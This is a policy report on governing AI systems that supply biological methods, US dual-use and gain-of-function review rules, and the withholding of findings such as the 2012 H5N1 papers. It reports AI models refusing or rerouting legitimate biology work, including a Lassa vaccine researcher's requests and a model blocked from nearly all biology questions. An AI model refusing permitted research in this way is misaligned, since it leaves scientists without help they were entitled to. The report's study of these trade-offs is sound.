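# Governance of AI tools that supply biological methods: dual-use review and the withholding of information

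## Biological methods, the AI tools that supply them, and dual use

Biologists increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to plan experiments, work out why they failed, and design proteins that do not exist in nature. Some of this help could also serve someone who wants to cause an epidemic or build a weapon. The companies that run the most capable systems therefore restrict what those systems will answer. Governments, universities and journals have long had rules for reviewing risky biological research, and must now decide whether those rules should also cover AI.

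Suppose a virologist asks an AI system for help with an experiment that could lead to a vaccine but also to a more dangerous pathogen. The system may give a full answer, a vague one or none, or pass the question to a weaker model. Its developer chose the response weeks or months earlier, for all requests of that kind, probably knowing nothing about this virologist or the laboratory that would do the work.

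Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company deliberately blocked Claude Fable 5 from answering almost all biology questions at release and sent them to a less capable model. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the block, which reduced the number of biology requests rerouted in its tests by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the less capable model. Anthropic acknowledged that this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research, and it has since opened a verification programme for life scientists.

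*When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how AI restrictions affected a researcher whose laboratory uses bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) to make vaccines. The researcher wanted to answer a call from the Nigerian government for a Lassa fever vaccine, and asked three AI systems how the virus's genetic diversity should guide the design. ChatGPT and Claude restricted their answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, helped, and the researcher now has vaccine components ready to test. The post is one person's undated account and does not give the wording of the requests, so an outsider cannot judge whether the restrictions were reasonable, but it does show that the three developers had set different limits.

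### What counts as a biological method

A biological method is a set of instructions, a design or troubleshooting advice that helps someone carry out a biological experiment. Methods fall between general facts about biology and the physical work of an experiment. The table illustrates these levels with green fluorescent protein, a harmless glowing protein that laboratories and schools use worldwide.

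| Level of help | What the person receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General fact | A statement about how living things work | Some jellyfish make a protein that glows green |
| Written protocol | Steps that another person could follow | A classroom guide to making harmless bacteria glow |
| Troubleshooting advice | A diagnosis of one particular attempt | Why one class's bacteria stayed dark |
| New design | A sequence or structure that nobody has made before | A glowing protein unlike any known one |
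| Execution | The physical work itself | A person or a robot makes the protein and measures its glow |

Only the middle three levels are strictly methods. General facts are in textbooks, and a rule that covered them would apply to every biology student. Execution is the point at which a plan begins to have physical consequences. *Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024) makes the same division, separating the path to a pathogen or toxin into a planning and design phase and a physical execution phase. Real research moves back and forth between the two, since scientists return to the plan when an experiment fails.

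Written protocols are the easiest of the methods to find. Scientific papers contain many of them because other scientists are supposed to be able to repeat the work, and as Batalis points out, much of what a chatbot offers was already available in papers, laboratory guides and online videos. Troubleshooting advice is scarcer because it responds to one person's equipment, materials and mistakes. It involves what biologists call tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, such as a baker's feel for when dough is ready. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) describes tacit knowledge in the laboratory as ranging from details specific to one set-up to the motor memory that comes with practice. Sandbrink thought that an AI assistant might supply some of this knowledge, but left open whether instructions in words could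 do enough for people with little laboratory experience.

The label "new design" can mislead because it covers such different things. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) describe a progression of separate technical achievements. It runs from predicting the structure of an existing protein, through improving a known sequence, designing a working protein, generating a whole genome and constructing a living organism, to constructing one with hazardous properties. The AI model ESM3 has produced a working green fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the nearest known fluorescent protein, yet the protein is harmless. Novelty alone is a poor indicator of danger, and Chan and colleagues argue that reviewers should concentrate on the capabilities that could lead to large-scale harm.

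### Three kinds of tool

General language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. They learn mainly from text, including scientific papers, and supply facts, protocols and troubleshooting advice in ordinary language. They also write computer code, which is important for biology. A few well-funded companies build the leading models, and most users reach them over the internet, so the company can control each answer. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download their parameters, and the developer then loses control over their use.

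Biological design tools are trained on data such as genetic sequences and protein structures, and they predict or generate proteins, genomes or other designs. AlphaFold predicts the shape a protein will fold into. ProteinMPNN does the reverse, proposing sequences that should fold into a given shape. These tools output sequences, coordinates and scores, without advice about what to do next, and using them has traditionally required both biological training and programming skill. Many come from academic groups that publish their software openly. A survey cited by Chan and colleagues counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Of the 57 leading tools it examined closely, 82.5% had at least one open-source component.

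An agent is a language model inside software that lets it plan a series of steps, run other programs and act on the results. Some agents only plan experiments, such as CRISPR-GPT, whose gene-editing plans junior researchers have carried out successfully. An agent connected to laboratory robots can also carry out experiments itself.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes how this works in a benign case. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks linked GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory, where people run robots remotely through software, to find a cheaper mixture for making green fluorescent protein outside living cells. GPT-5 proposed a batch of mixtures, a separate program checked that the robots could prepare them, and the robots made and measured them. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next batch. Over six rounds, the system tested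 more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the production cost by 40% compared with the previous best.

The experiment covered one protein and one production system, and people still handled the reagents and improved the protocols. Riddle reported in *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (2026) that builders of such laboratories want robots to take over the most laborious bench work. Experts interviewed by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation, for its *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) said that cloud laboratories could automate particular workflows but could not handle the range of tasks that a human researcher performs.

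### Language models and design tools since 2023

Much policy thinking still starts from a distinction that Sandbrink drew in 2023 between language models and biological design tools. Sandbrink argued that language models lower the barriers to misuse by making existing knowledge accessible to more people, while design tools raise the maximum possible harm because they could let skilled groups make agents worse than any now known. The two kinds of tool would therefore empower different people and need different controls. Language models would call for restricted access, and design tools for closer monitoring and better screening of synthetic DNA orders. Sandbrink also warned that combining the tools could give many people the ability to cause the greater harm.

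In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Halstead described how a general model might take a plain-language request, choose and program the right biological tool, and translate the technical result back into plain language. Halstead judged that the systems of the time were not mature enough to let a novice use biological tools this way.

In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) tested how well general models could redesign a viral protein. They divided the work into one planning task and eight computational tasks, and left the virus's name and the scoring details out of the paper. They gave the tasks to 15 language models, most of them from 2025, and gave three of the tasks to 11 human specialists. Seven models refused every task. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.88 out of 1 for their plans, compared with 0.55 for the specialists,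 who had an hour to write theirs. The specialists averaged 0.86 on running the design software. Claude Sonnet 4 matched that score, and no model clearly beat it.

The models were unreliable. Only Gemini 3 Pro got a perfect score at least once on each of the eight steps, and multiplying its success rates, as the paper suggests, gives it about a 3% chance of completing the whole chain without a fault.

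That figure is probably out of date. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), published in August, newer Claude models ran entire campaigns to design binders with minimal human involvement. Binders are small proteins that attach to a chosen target, and designing them is an early step in making many drugs. Claude decided where on each target to aim, ran publicly available design tools, discarded weak candidates and improved the rest. Two outside companies made and tested the results. Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound their target, and Claude succeeded against 14 of 15 targets. The success rate was between 22% and 35%, depending on the set-up, compared with a typical rate of 10% to 15%. The campaigns started from a long set of written instructions on protein design and used a great deal of computing power, so they do not show what a novice with an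 ordinary subscription could achieve. Designing a protein that binds to a target is also very different from making a pathogen.

The 2023 distinction between language models and biological design tools is now mostly technical. Specialist tools still generate the structures and sequences, and NTI found that purpose-built tools continued to beat large general biological models on specific tasks. The developers also differ, since a few companies make the language models, while hundreds of groups that usually publish openly make the design tools. But a reviewer can no longer rely on the distinction to judge who can use a design tool, because coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex now turn high-level directions into working runs of biological software. In April 2026 OpenAI also released GPT-Rosalind, a language model for biology that connects to more than 50 scientific tools and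 data sources. Assessing a language model or a design tool alone will miss what the two can do together. The pairing also gives the language model's developer a form of control that the maker of an open design tool lacks, because the model can refuse to help. Seven models refused every task in the study by Cai and colleagues, though anyone with the right skills could still have downloaded and run the software.

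### Dual use and the hazards around it

Dual-use research has legitimate aims, but its results or methods could also be used to cause harm. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a medicine for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. Without context, a request for help with that work would have looked like a request for help with a poison. The underlying science is the same whatever the intention, so it is often hard to tell a method's purpose from its text.

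Biosafety and biosecurity differ in how the harm arises. Biosafety deals with accidents in legitimate work, such as exposure to a microbe or its escape. Biosecurity deals with the deliberate or unauthorised creation, acquisition or release of harmful agents. A sealed lid that keeps droplets inside a centrifuge is a biosafety measure, while a lock on the sample freezer is a biosecurity measure. The same AI answer can raise either concern. A detailed protocol is mainly a biosafety problem if a careless amateur uses it, but a biosecurity problem if the user is skilled and means harm. Most restrictions that AI developers have placed on biology are meant to address biosecurity.

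The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. For example, botanists want the exact location of a rare orchid for their records, but collectors could use it to dig up the plant. A false protocol is not an information hazard, because the definition covers only true information. Physical things can be locked up and sometimes recovered, but nobody can recall a fact once it has spread. Sandbrink added that language models may make the problem worse because they can point a user directly to the research most open to misuse, which is otherwise scattered among thousands of harmless papers.

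### The model, the request, the user and the experiment

The danger of an answer depends on more than its content. Chan and colleagues list other factors: what the AI system can do, who uses it, that person's expertise and intent, their access to laboratories and materials, and the safeguards in place. For review, these factors reduce to four things that someone could examine.

Before a model is released, a reviewer can assess what it can do, what data its developers trained it on, which tools it can operate, and whether outsiders will be able to download it. One assessment covers every user, but the reviewer has to treat vaccine designers and would-be attackers alike.

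A request here means the question together with the answer the system is about to give. Software can check a request within moments, and can do so millions of times a day. Dual use weakens this check because, as Anthropic warns, capable people who mean harm know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research.

Checks on the user cover identity, training, employer and stated purpose. They can resolve much of the ambiguity in the wording of a request, but they cause delays and exclude people who do not belong to a recognised institution. They do little to stop insiders, whose credentials are genuine.

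Review committees in the life sciences have traditionally examined experiments. They can ask which organism the work involves, what the result might be able to do, and how the laboratory will contain it. The US policy of July 2026 on dangerous gain-of-function research also focuses on the experiment, singling out work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven listed ways. AI developers rarely have this information about an experiment, and the conversation in which a scientist and an AI system planned it is rarely available to the committee.

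The Lassa vaccine case shows how the four can support different conclusions. The request concerned a dangerous virus, which is enough to explain two restricted answers. The user was a scientist responding to a government's public call. The planned experiment was to put fragments of the virus on the surface of phages, which infect only bacteria, and this is far less worrying than growing the virus itself. As far as the account shows, ChatGPT and Claude could not check who the user was or what experiment was planned.

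## How dual-use review of life-science research works

Governments can review risky experiments mainly because they fund so many of them. A funding agency can require a scientist to explain a project before releasing the money, and can take the money back if the work departs from the agreed plan. Most American rules on dual-use research rely on this power over grants, so they bind federally funded university laboratories much more tightly than companies that spend their own money.

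Any system of review has five parts: a trigger, something to review, a reviewer, a test and a means of enforcement. In dual-use review, the trigger may be a listed organism or a feared result. The thing under review is usually a grant proposal, and the reviewer may be a university committee, the funding agency or a separate board. The test either weighs risks against benefits or rules out some outcomes altogether, and enforcement usually means loss of funding. A weakness in one part can undermine the others. For example, a strict board achieves little if only one proposal a year meets the trigger.

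### The American rules from 2004 to 2025

In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually known as the Fink report. It listed seven kinds of "experiments of concern" that deserved discussion before anyone carried them out or published them. These included experiments that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a pathogen resistant to drugs or help it to spread. The committee wanted scientists to do most of the reviewing themselves, through universities' existing biosafety committees, and proposed a national advisory board.

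The US government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises it on request and has no power to stop an experiment. The board has up to 25 voting members from fields that include microbiology, law enforcement and scientific publishing, according to the National Institutes of Health page *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*. Its best-known case, in 2011 and 2012, concerned the publication of two studies of H5N1 bird flu.

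NIH had paid for those studies, and the argument over them led to firmer rules. A 2012 policy required federal agencies to search their own portfolios for projects that combined one of 15 listed agents and toxins with one of seven listed effects. A 2014 policy extended the duty to universities and other institutions, which had to form review committees. Neither policy covered worrying experiments on unlisted organisms.

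In October 2014 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy paused funding for some research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) attributes the pause to the H5N1 dispute and to unrelated safety incidents in government laboratories. NIH's infectious-disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects that it thought the pause covered.

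The pause was replaced in 2017 by a framework for "potential pandemic pathogens", meaning pathogens likely to spread widely among people and make them seriously ill. Researchers who expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced version of one needed a review by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) before they could receive its funding. No other department set up such a process. Klotz and Koblentz wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the principles were reasonable but the review process needed strengthening. The HHS review panel went on to review only a handful of experiments, according to Reason (2025).

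The number was low partly because the funding agency decided which projects the panel saw. The Congressional Research Service describes a dispute about coronavirus research that NIH had funded, through the EcoHealth Alliance, at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Critics argued that the 2014 pause should have covered the project and that the 2017 panel should have reviewed it. Others replied that the work had not made the virus more transmissible, because the original could already infect human cells. NIH concluded that the project met the criteria for neither the pause nor the panel's review, so the panel did not examine it.

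GAO, Congress's auditor, found that HHS reviewers generally assessed the pathogen, the experiment and the proposed safeguards, and could refuse funding if the risks remained too high. But HHS did not always share key information about these reviews with the public, and outsiders could rarely check the decisions.

A new policy in May 2024 tried to unify oversight. It lengthened the list of agents subject to ordinary dual-use review and put pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential in a separate, stricter category. *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a *Science* report reposted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, noted that more studies would need special review, although the rules were narrower than those proposed the year before. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticised the government's approach as too weak, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024)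 of *The New York Times* that the policy deserved an A minus. He found it clearer and more specific than the old guidance but regretted that the public would still not get detailed information about risky projects.

The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required OSTP to revise or replace the policy within 120 days and agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. In July the Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that it was unclear whether the older policies still applied to research that the 2024 policy would have covered. NIH meanwhile suspended 40 projects. About half involved tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*.

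Carrie Wolinetz (2024), a former head of science policy at NIH, told a Senate committee that American oversight of pathogen research was arguably the most rigorous in the world, but conceded that each policy had been a reaction to the threat most visible at the time. Much of the overlap between the rules comes from this history.

### The July 2026 policy, step by step

The replacement is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which is dated 20 July and which the White House released on 28 July. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research (DGOF). Research falls into that category if it meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one of these outcomes:

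1. The agent does more harm. This includes the creation of mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life.
2. Immunity or vaccines work less well against it.
3. It resists useful drugs or other countermeasures, or becomes harder to detect.
4. It becomes more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse.
5. It infects different species or different tissues.
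6. A human, animal or plant population becomes more susceptible to it.
7. An eradicated or extinct agent exists again.

The work must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of hospital admissions or heavy losses in farming. The seven outcomes are nearly the same as the seven effects in the 2012 policy. But the list of 15 agents is gone, and research that once called for extra scrutiny now gets no federal money.

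"Potential DGOF" is research that could produce one of the seven outcomes and have serious consequences. An agency may fund it only after a review intended to ensure it is not DGOF.

Suppose a university team wants a federal grant to study why tuberculosis sometimes stops responding to an antibiotic. Before applying, the lead scientist, or principal investigator, must decide whether the project is dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research or potential DGOF research, and attest to the answer in writing. A "no" is called a negative attestation. If nobody challenges it, the proposal proceeds like any other.

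If the scientist thinks the project might qualify, it goes to the university's institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people who know enough biology to judge the work and have no conflict of interest. The committee and the scientist write an initial analysis of risks and benefits, which must be complete before the university submits the proposal. A designated official certifies that the application is accurate. The U.S. Government policy encourages universities to include local residents on the committee but does not require it. The *Institutional Review Entity Charter* of UNT Health, a Texas university, was written for the earlier rules. It assigns the work to the existing biosafety committee but excludes that committee's community members.

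The funding agency then checks the attestations and looks for risky projects that applicants missed. If the agency is considering funding the tuberculosis project and regards it as potential DGOF, it asks for a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must describe any changes that would keep the experiment from becoming DGOF. It may also cover computer security, laboratory access and early notice to journals.

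These documents go to a single independent third-party review body that serves every federal agency. It should give its recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 days in expedited cases such as a declared health emergency. The funding agency makes the final decision. If the project goes ahead, the university committee checks it at least once a year. A scientist who finds that the work may have become DGOF must stop immediately and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours.

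The review body may randomly audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year, but the policy sets no minimum. A scientist or institution that violates the policy can lose current federal funding and be banned from new life-science grants for up to five years. Award terms must also make compliance "material" to payment under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover triple damages from people who obtain its money through false statements.

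Lying can lead to a ban, and so can failing to recognise and report DGOF that nobody had anticipated. The government may also treat one employee's violation as the institution's. Flagging a harmless project delays it by some months, but missing a dangerous one could lose a university years of funding. Cautious universities will therefore probably make many unnecessary referrals, which the new body will have to deal with.

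The body created in 2026 also has limited independence. The funding agencies set it up, government officials sit on it alongside outside experts, and the Executive Office of the President has the final say over how agencies implement the policy. The *Risky Research Review Act*, a 2024 U.S. Senate bill, proposed a more separate body, a Life Sciences Research Security Board established by statute as an independent agency. The 2026 body must still name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and report publicly each year on its recommendations, which partly addresses GAO's complaint.

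| | 2012 and 2014 policies | 2017 framework | July 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One of 15 listed agents and one of seven effects | An enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic | Any biological agent, one of seven outcomes and possible serious harm to society |
| Under review | Projects and their risk plans | Proposals that HHS might fund | Attestations for all proposals, and full assessments for potential DGOF |
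| Reviewer | University committee and funding agency | HHS panel | Scientist, university committee, funding agency and one federal review body |
| Test | Whether the benefits justify the risks | Whether the benefits justify the risks and no safer method would do | Whether the project avoids becoming DGOF |
| Enforcement | Loss of funding | Refusal of funding, or conditions on it | Loss of funding, bans of up to five years and other legal penalties |

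The policy also covers research abroad. It bans federal funding for life-science research in "countries of concern", including China, and requires agencies to check safety standards in other countries before funding work there. Purely computational research is outside the ban unless it involves one of these foreign entities. However, Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that OSTP will convene a group to monitor developments in AI and biology.

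### From a list of agents to a test of consequences

A scientist can check a list of agents in a minute, and two universities will usually reach the same answer. But a list can miss a dangerous experiment on an unlisted organism, and it cannot include an organism that nobody has made yet. This second gap becomes more important as biological design tools improve.

Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the new policy as a shift in focus from a limited list of regulated pathogens to the potential consequences of research. This shift had partly begun with the 2017 framework, which defined its pathogens by how they spread and how ill they made people. But that framework applied only to agents that might cause a human pandemic, and the 2026 policy has no such limit.

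Its definition of a biological agent excludes very little. Any microorganism qualifies if it can harm a living thing or spoil food, water or equipment, so bread mould counts, as do the bacteriophages from the Lassa vaccine project, which kill bacteria. Changing which bacteria a phage can infect alters its host range, which is the fifth outcome on the list. The phage work escapes the ban only because nobody would expect it to cause a surge of hospital admissions. The phrase "significant negative societal consequences" is therefore almost the only criterion that separates dangerous research from ordinary microbiology.

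The U.S. Government policy covers harm to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security and the environment. That harm can come from the information an experiment produces (an information hazard), so an experiment could be too dangerous to fund even if the laboratory were perfectly safe.

The policy gives less guidance on probability. Research "has the potential" for an outcome if scientists with relevant expertise would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy does not define "substantial risk", the threshold at which research is prohibited rather than reviewed. Two competent committees could therefore agree on every fact about the tuberculosis project and still put it in different categories.

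The policy is also unclear about whether reviewers should consider benefits. Its opening section describes DGOF as work that nobody should support, at home or abroad. According to a footnote to the definition, however, some of this research will help produce medical countermeasures, and that benefit should be weighed against the possible harm. A reviewer who relied on the footnote could approve a vaccine project that a reviewer who relied on the opening section would reject.

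### Whether the new system is running

The policy gave agencies 90 days to establish the review body and 120 days to issue guidance to institutions. Counted from 20 July, the deadlines were 18 October and 17 November 2026. 虎嗅网 gives 26 October for the review body, which is 90 days after the public release. Both deadlines had passed by early December on either count, but it is not clear whether the agencies met them.

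The review criteria are also uncertain. The policy lists the expertise that the review body needs, from clinical medicine to cybersecurity, and requires the body to consider the risk-benefit assessment and the plan for preventing DGOF. But it leaves the body to write its own charter, procedures and detailed criteria. Until those are public, a scientist cannot know what likelihood is too high or how large a benefit must be to count.

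The agencies may also have more than 120 days to issue guidance, because one section of the policy gives them 120 days and another gives them 180, which would run to 16 January 2027. Institutions have the same 180 days to set up their review committees. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant holders, uses the 120-day figure. Under the notice, projects that NIH has already flagged stay suspended until both the guidance and the review body exist, so a delay in either would prolong the suspension.

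Some scepticism about the timetable is reasonable, because the executive order of May 2025 allowed 120 days for the policy itself and OSTP took more than 14 months.

### The case for the policy and the objections to it

The government's main argument for its policy on high-risk life-science research is that funding agencies will no longer be able to judge their own work, as Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, wrote in *The Wall Street Journal*. His official statement, *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), adds that the policy is the first explicit prohibition on research of this kind. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a page by ASPR, the preparedness office within HHS, argues that the policy replaces several complex and subjective rules with "a single, clear standard" and will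 restore public trust.

Some of the critics want tighter controls too. Lipsitch told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the ways officials might apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Lipsitch had praised the 2024 policy for its clarity, which makes the claim of a clear standard hard to accept. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, told Reardon that the policy seemed intended to "put a chill" on infectious-disease research in general. 虎嗅网 includes Gronvall's more practical objection that researchers often cannot predict the result of an experiment, which is why they do it.

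Experts called the executive order vague and too broad when it appeared in May 2025, as the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health noted, and the policy largely kept the order's language. The 40 suspended projects show how broadly that language can be applied. They included work on tuberculosis, which scientists do not usually regard as a likely cause of a dangerous outbreak because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it. Other suspended projects studied antibodies against deadly viruses and did not work directly with pathogens. According to Reason, even critics of gain-of-function research objected to the list because it included bacteria and fungi that posed minimal risk to the public.

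NIH chose those projects before the new policy existed, so we cannot infer from them how the review body will decide. But the order already required both a listed outcome and possible serious consequences, and the second requirement evidently did not keep low-risk projects off the list. A review body with its own experts might apply that requirement better, but it would need to do so consistently and publish enough of its reasoning for universities to learn which projects meet it.

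The deeper disagreement is over the value of the forbidden experiments. Supporters of gain-of-function research argue that viruses mutate anyway, and that scientists who know which changes matter can prepare vaccines and monitor outbreaks for warning signs. Opponents answer that an accident could start the kind of pandemic the research is meant to prevent, and that safer methods, such as work on universal vaccines, would bring many of the same benefits. Lipsitch has also questioned how well laboratory results predict what happens elsewhere, because chance plays a large part in evolution. In the same PolitiFact article, the virologist Felicia Goodrum argues that much of this research has vast benefits and very little risk, and that universities and funders already review it carefully.

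Accident statistics might narrow this disagreement, but they are poor. According to the Congressional Research Service, no single repository collects reports of laboratory incidents, and some reports never leave the institution where the incident happened. Some researchers conclude that a risk-benefit assessment cannot give a reliable answer. Others reply that people in other fields often make such assessments with incomplete data. The 2026 policy is consistent with the second view for potential DGOF, because it requires an assessment of every such project, but its answer for DGOF is mostly fixed in advance.

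Professional bodies have focused on the drawbacks of stopping broad categories of research. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) supports strong oversight but warned that this approach would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP News' *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the money would be better spent on safe facilities and training. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the infection-control consultant Brenna Doran asked which gap in existing safeguards another committee would fill and who would choose its members.

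Under the 2017 framework, an agency could fund a project and also decide that it needed no outside review. A fair answer to the first half of Doran's question is that the new attestations and audits make this harder to do unnoticed. This improvement did not require a ban or such a broad definition, because the government could have had an independent body review a narrower class of experiments.

### Privately funded research, and two other models

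The consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that the private sector conducts about a quarter of US research on human pathogens, according to the Congressional Research Service. How much of this research the new policy covers depends on where the research is done.

Under U.S. Government policy, a university that receives federal life-science money must check all its life-science research for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, including projects that a company or charity pays for. Every year it must report any DGOF or potential DGOF among those outside-funded projects to its main federal funder. The policy strongly encourages the university to stop such work, but the funding ban covers only federal money. A company with no federal funding has no duty to evaluate or report anything. The policy urges it to adopt equivalent procedures and warns that not doing so could count against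 it if it later applies for grants or contracts.

Private laboratories must still obey other laws. The Federal Select Agent Program, for example, regulates anyone who holds certain dangerous agents and toxins, whoever pays for the work. But it covers only the agents and toxins on its list, a weakness the new policy was meant to remove. The White House accepts that a ban on all DGOF would need further legislation, and has asked an interagency group to explore the options. Meanwhile, a privately funded experiment on an unlisted agent can go ahead without any of the reviews described above.

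Israel has closed part of this gap by statute. Its 2008 law on research into biological disease agents requires public and private laboratories to have authorisation before they hold or study listed agents. Because the duty comes from the law itself, a company cannot avoid it by refusing public money. However, the law applies only to listed agents, while the United States' rules now cover a wider range of organisms but fewer institutions.

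The World Health Organization's (WHO) 2022 global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences treats oversight of dual-use research as one of three parts of managing biological risk, alongside biosafety and laboratory biosecurity. It offers principles and practical tools to governments, funders, institutions and publishers, and an advisory group helps WHO advise countries on using them. Countries can adapt the framework to their own laws and resources, which is useful where no review system exists. WHO cannot compel any country to adopt it, and cannot penalise a laboratory that ignores it.

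## Withholding scientific findings: redaction, delay and restricted access

Reviewers who approve an experiment cannot know its results in advance. If a finished study contains something dangerous, the main choice left is who may read it. Governments and journals have often had to decide this quickly and with few legal powers. They can withhold a finding in five ways.

| Form of withholding | Who decides | What the public can read |
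|---|---|---|
| Classification | A government, which can punish disclosure | Usually nothing |
| Refusal to publish | A journal's editors, or the scientists themselves | Nothing in that journal, though another may accept the paper |
| Redaction | Authors and editors, sometimes at a government's request | The conclusions, without some of the methods or data |
| Delay | Authors and editors | Everything, but later |
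| Release to approved readers | Whoever holds the sensitive material | A public version, while approved people can also see the rest |

Redaction alone would keep a method from vaccine developers as well as terrorists, so proposals to redact a paper tend to include a way to give the missing parts to people who need them. Delaying publication helps when someone can fix the danger in the meantime, as with a flaw in security software, but it does little about a method that will be just as dangerous in ten years.

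### Classification as the American rule

The American rule on restricting federally funded science dates from the Cold War, when officials feared that the Soviet bloc was gathering technology from American universities. A National Academy of Sciences study had concluded in 1982, however, that open scientific communication contributed little to the problem. The results of "fundamental research" should stay unrestricted as far as possible under the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), better known as NSDD-189. The term means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Where national security requires control, the government must use classification. An agency is supposed to decide whether to classify a project before it awards the grant. If it does not classify the work, the government may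 not restrict how scientists conduct or report it unless a statute says otherwise.

If officials classify a study of a dangerous virus, most of the doctors and vaccine developers who could use it will never see it. If they leave it unclassified, they can usually only ask its authors and the journal to withhold details. The 2012 policy on dual-use research stayed within these limits. When other precautions were not enough, an agency could request voluntary redaction, classify the research or stop funding it.

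An agency might require scientists to submit their manuscripts for a security review as a condition of a grant. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013) explains that this can backfire, because fundamental research is exempt from American export controls only if nobody reviews it for security reasons before publication. Without the exemption, a professor might need a licence to discuss the results with a foreign student in the same laboratory, because export law treats telling a foreign national something inside the United States as an export. Some universities refuse grants with these conditions.

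### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that seldom infects people but often kills those it does. By February 2013 the WHO had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, and nearly all known infections came from close contact with poultry. In 2011 two teams with NIH funding showed that altered forms of the virus could spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam announced his team's result at a conference in Malta that September and sent the paper to the American journal *Science*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin-Madison sent a similar paper to the British journal *Nature*. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIH did not know that the results were dual-use until the teams submitted their manuscripts.

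US officials asked NSABB, the government's biosecurity advisory board, to review both papers. The board voted unanimously against publishing either in full, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. It asked the journals to print the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It also wanted the authors to say more about the work's purpose, its possible benefits and their safety precautions. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), nobody had been sure before these experiments that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, and the board wanted to publicize that warning without revealing how to make such a virus.

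*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out that NSABB had no legal authority over the papers. HHS endorsed the board's advice but could not enforce it either, and had once failed to persuade a different journal not to publish a worrying paper. This time the scientists and editors accepted redaction on conditions, according to Murdock and Koepsell (2014) in *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. The editors made their next steps depend on whether the US government could get the omitted details to those who needed them. Leading flu researchers paused experiments of this kind until January 2013.

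The plan now depended on a system for approving readers, which did not exist. To build one, the government would have had to define which information qualified, find an organisation to store it, judge every present and future applicant, and decide how to punish people who passed it on. A public laboratory in a country where H5N1 was killing poultry clearly needed the full papers, but officials would have had to vet its staff, comply with the export laws of at least two countries, and trust that nobody would show the file to a colleague. Some of the information was also hard to withdraw, because scientists discuss results at seminars and conferences long before they publish, and Fouchier had already spoken in Malta.

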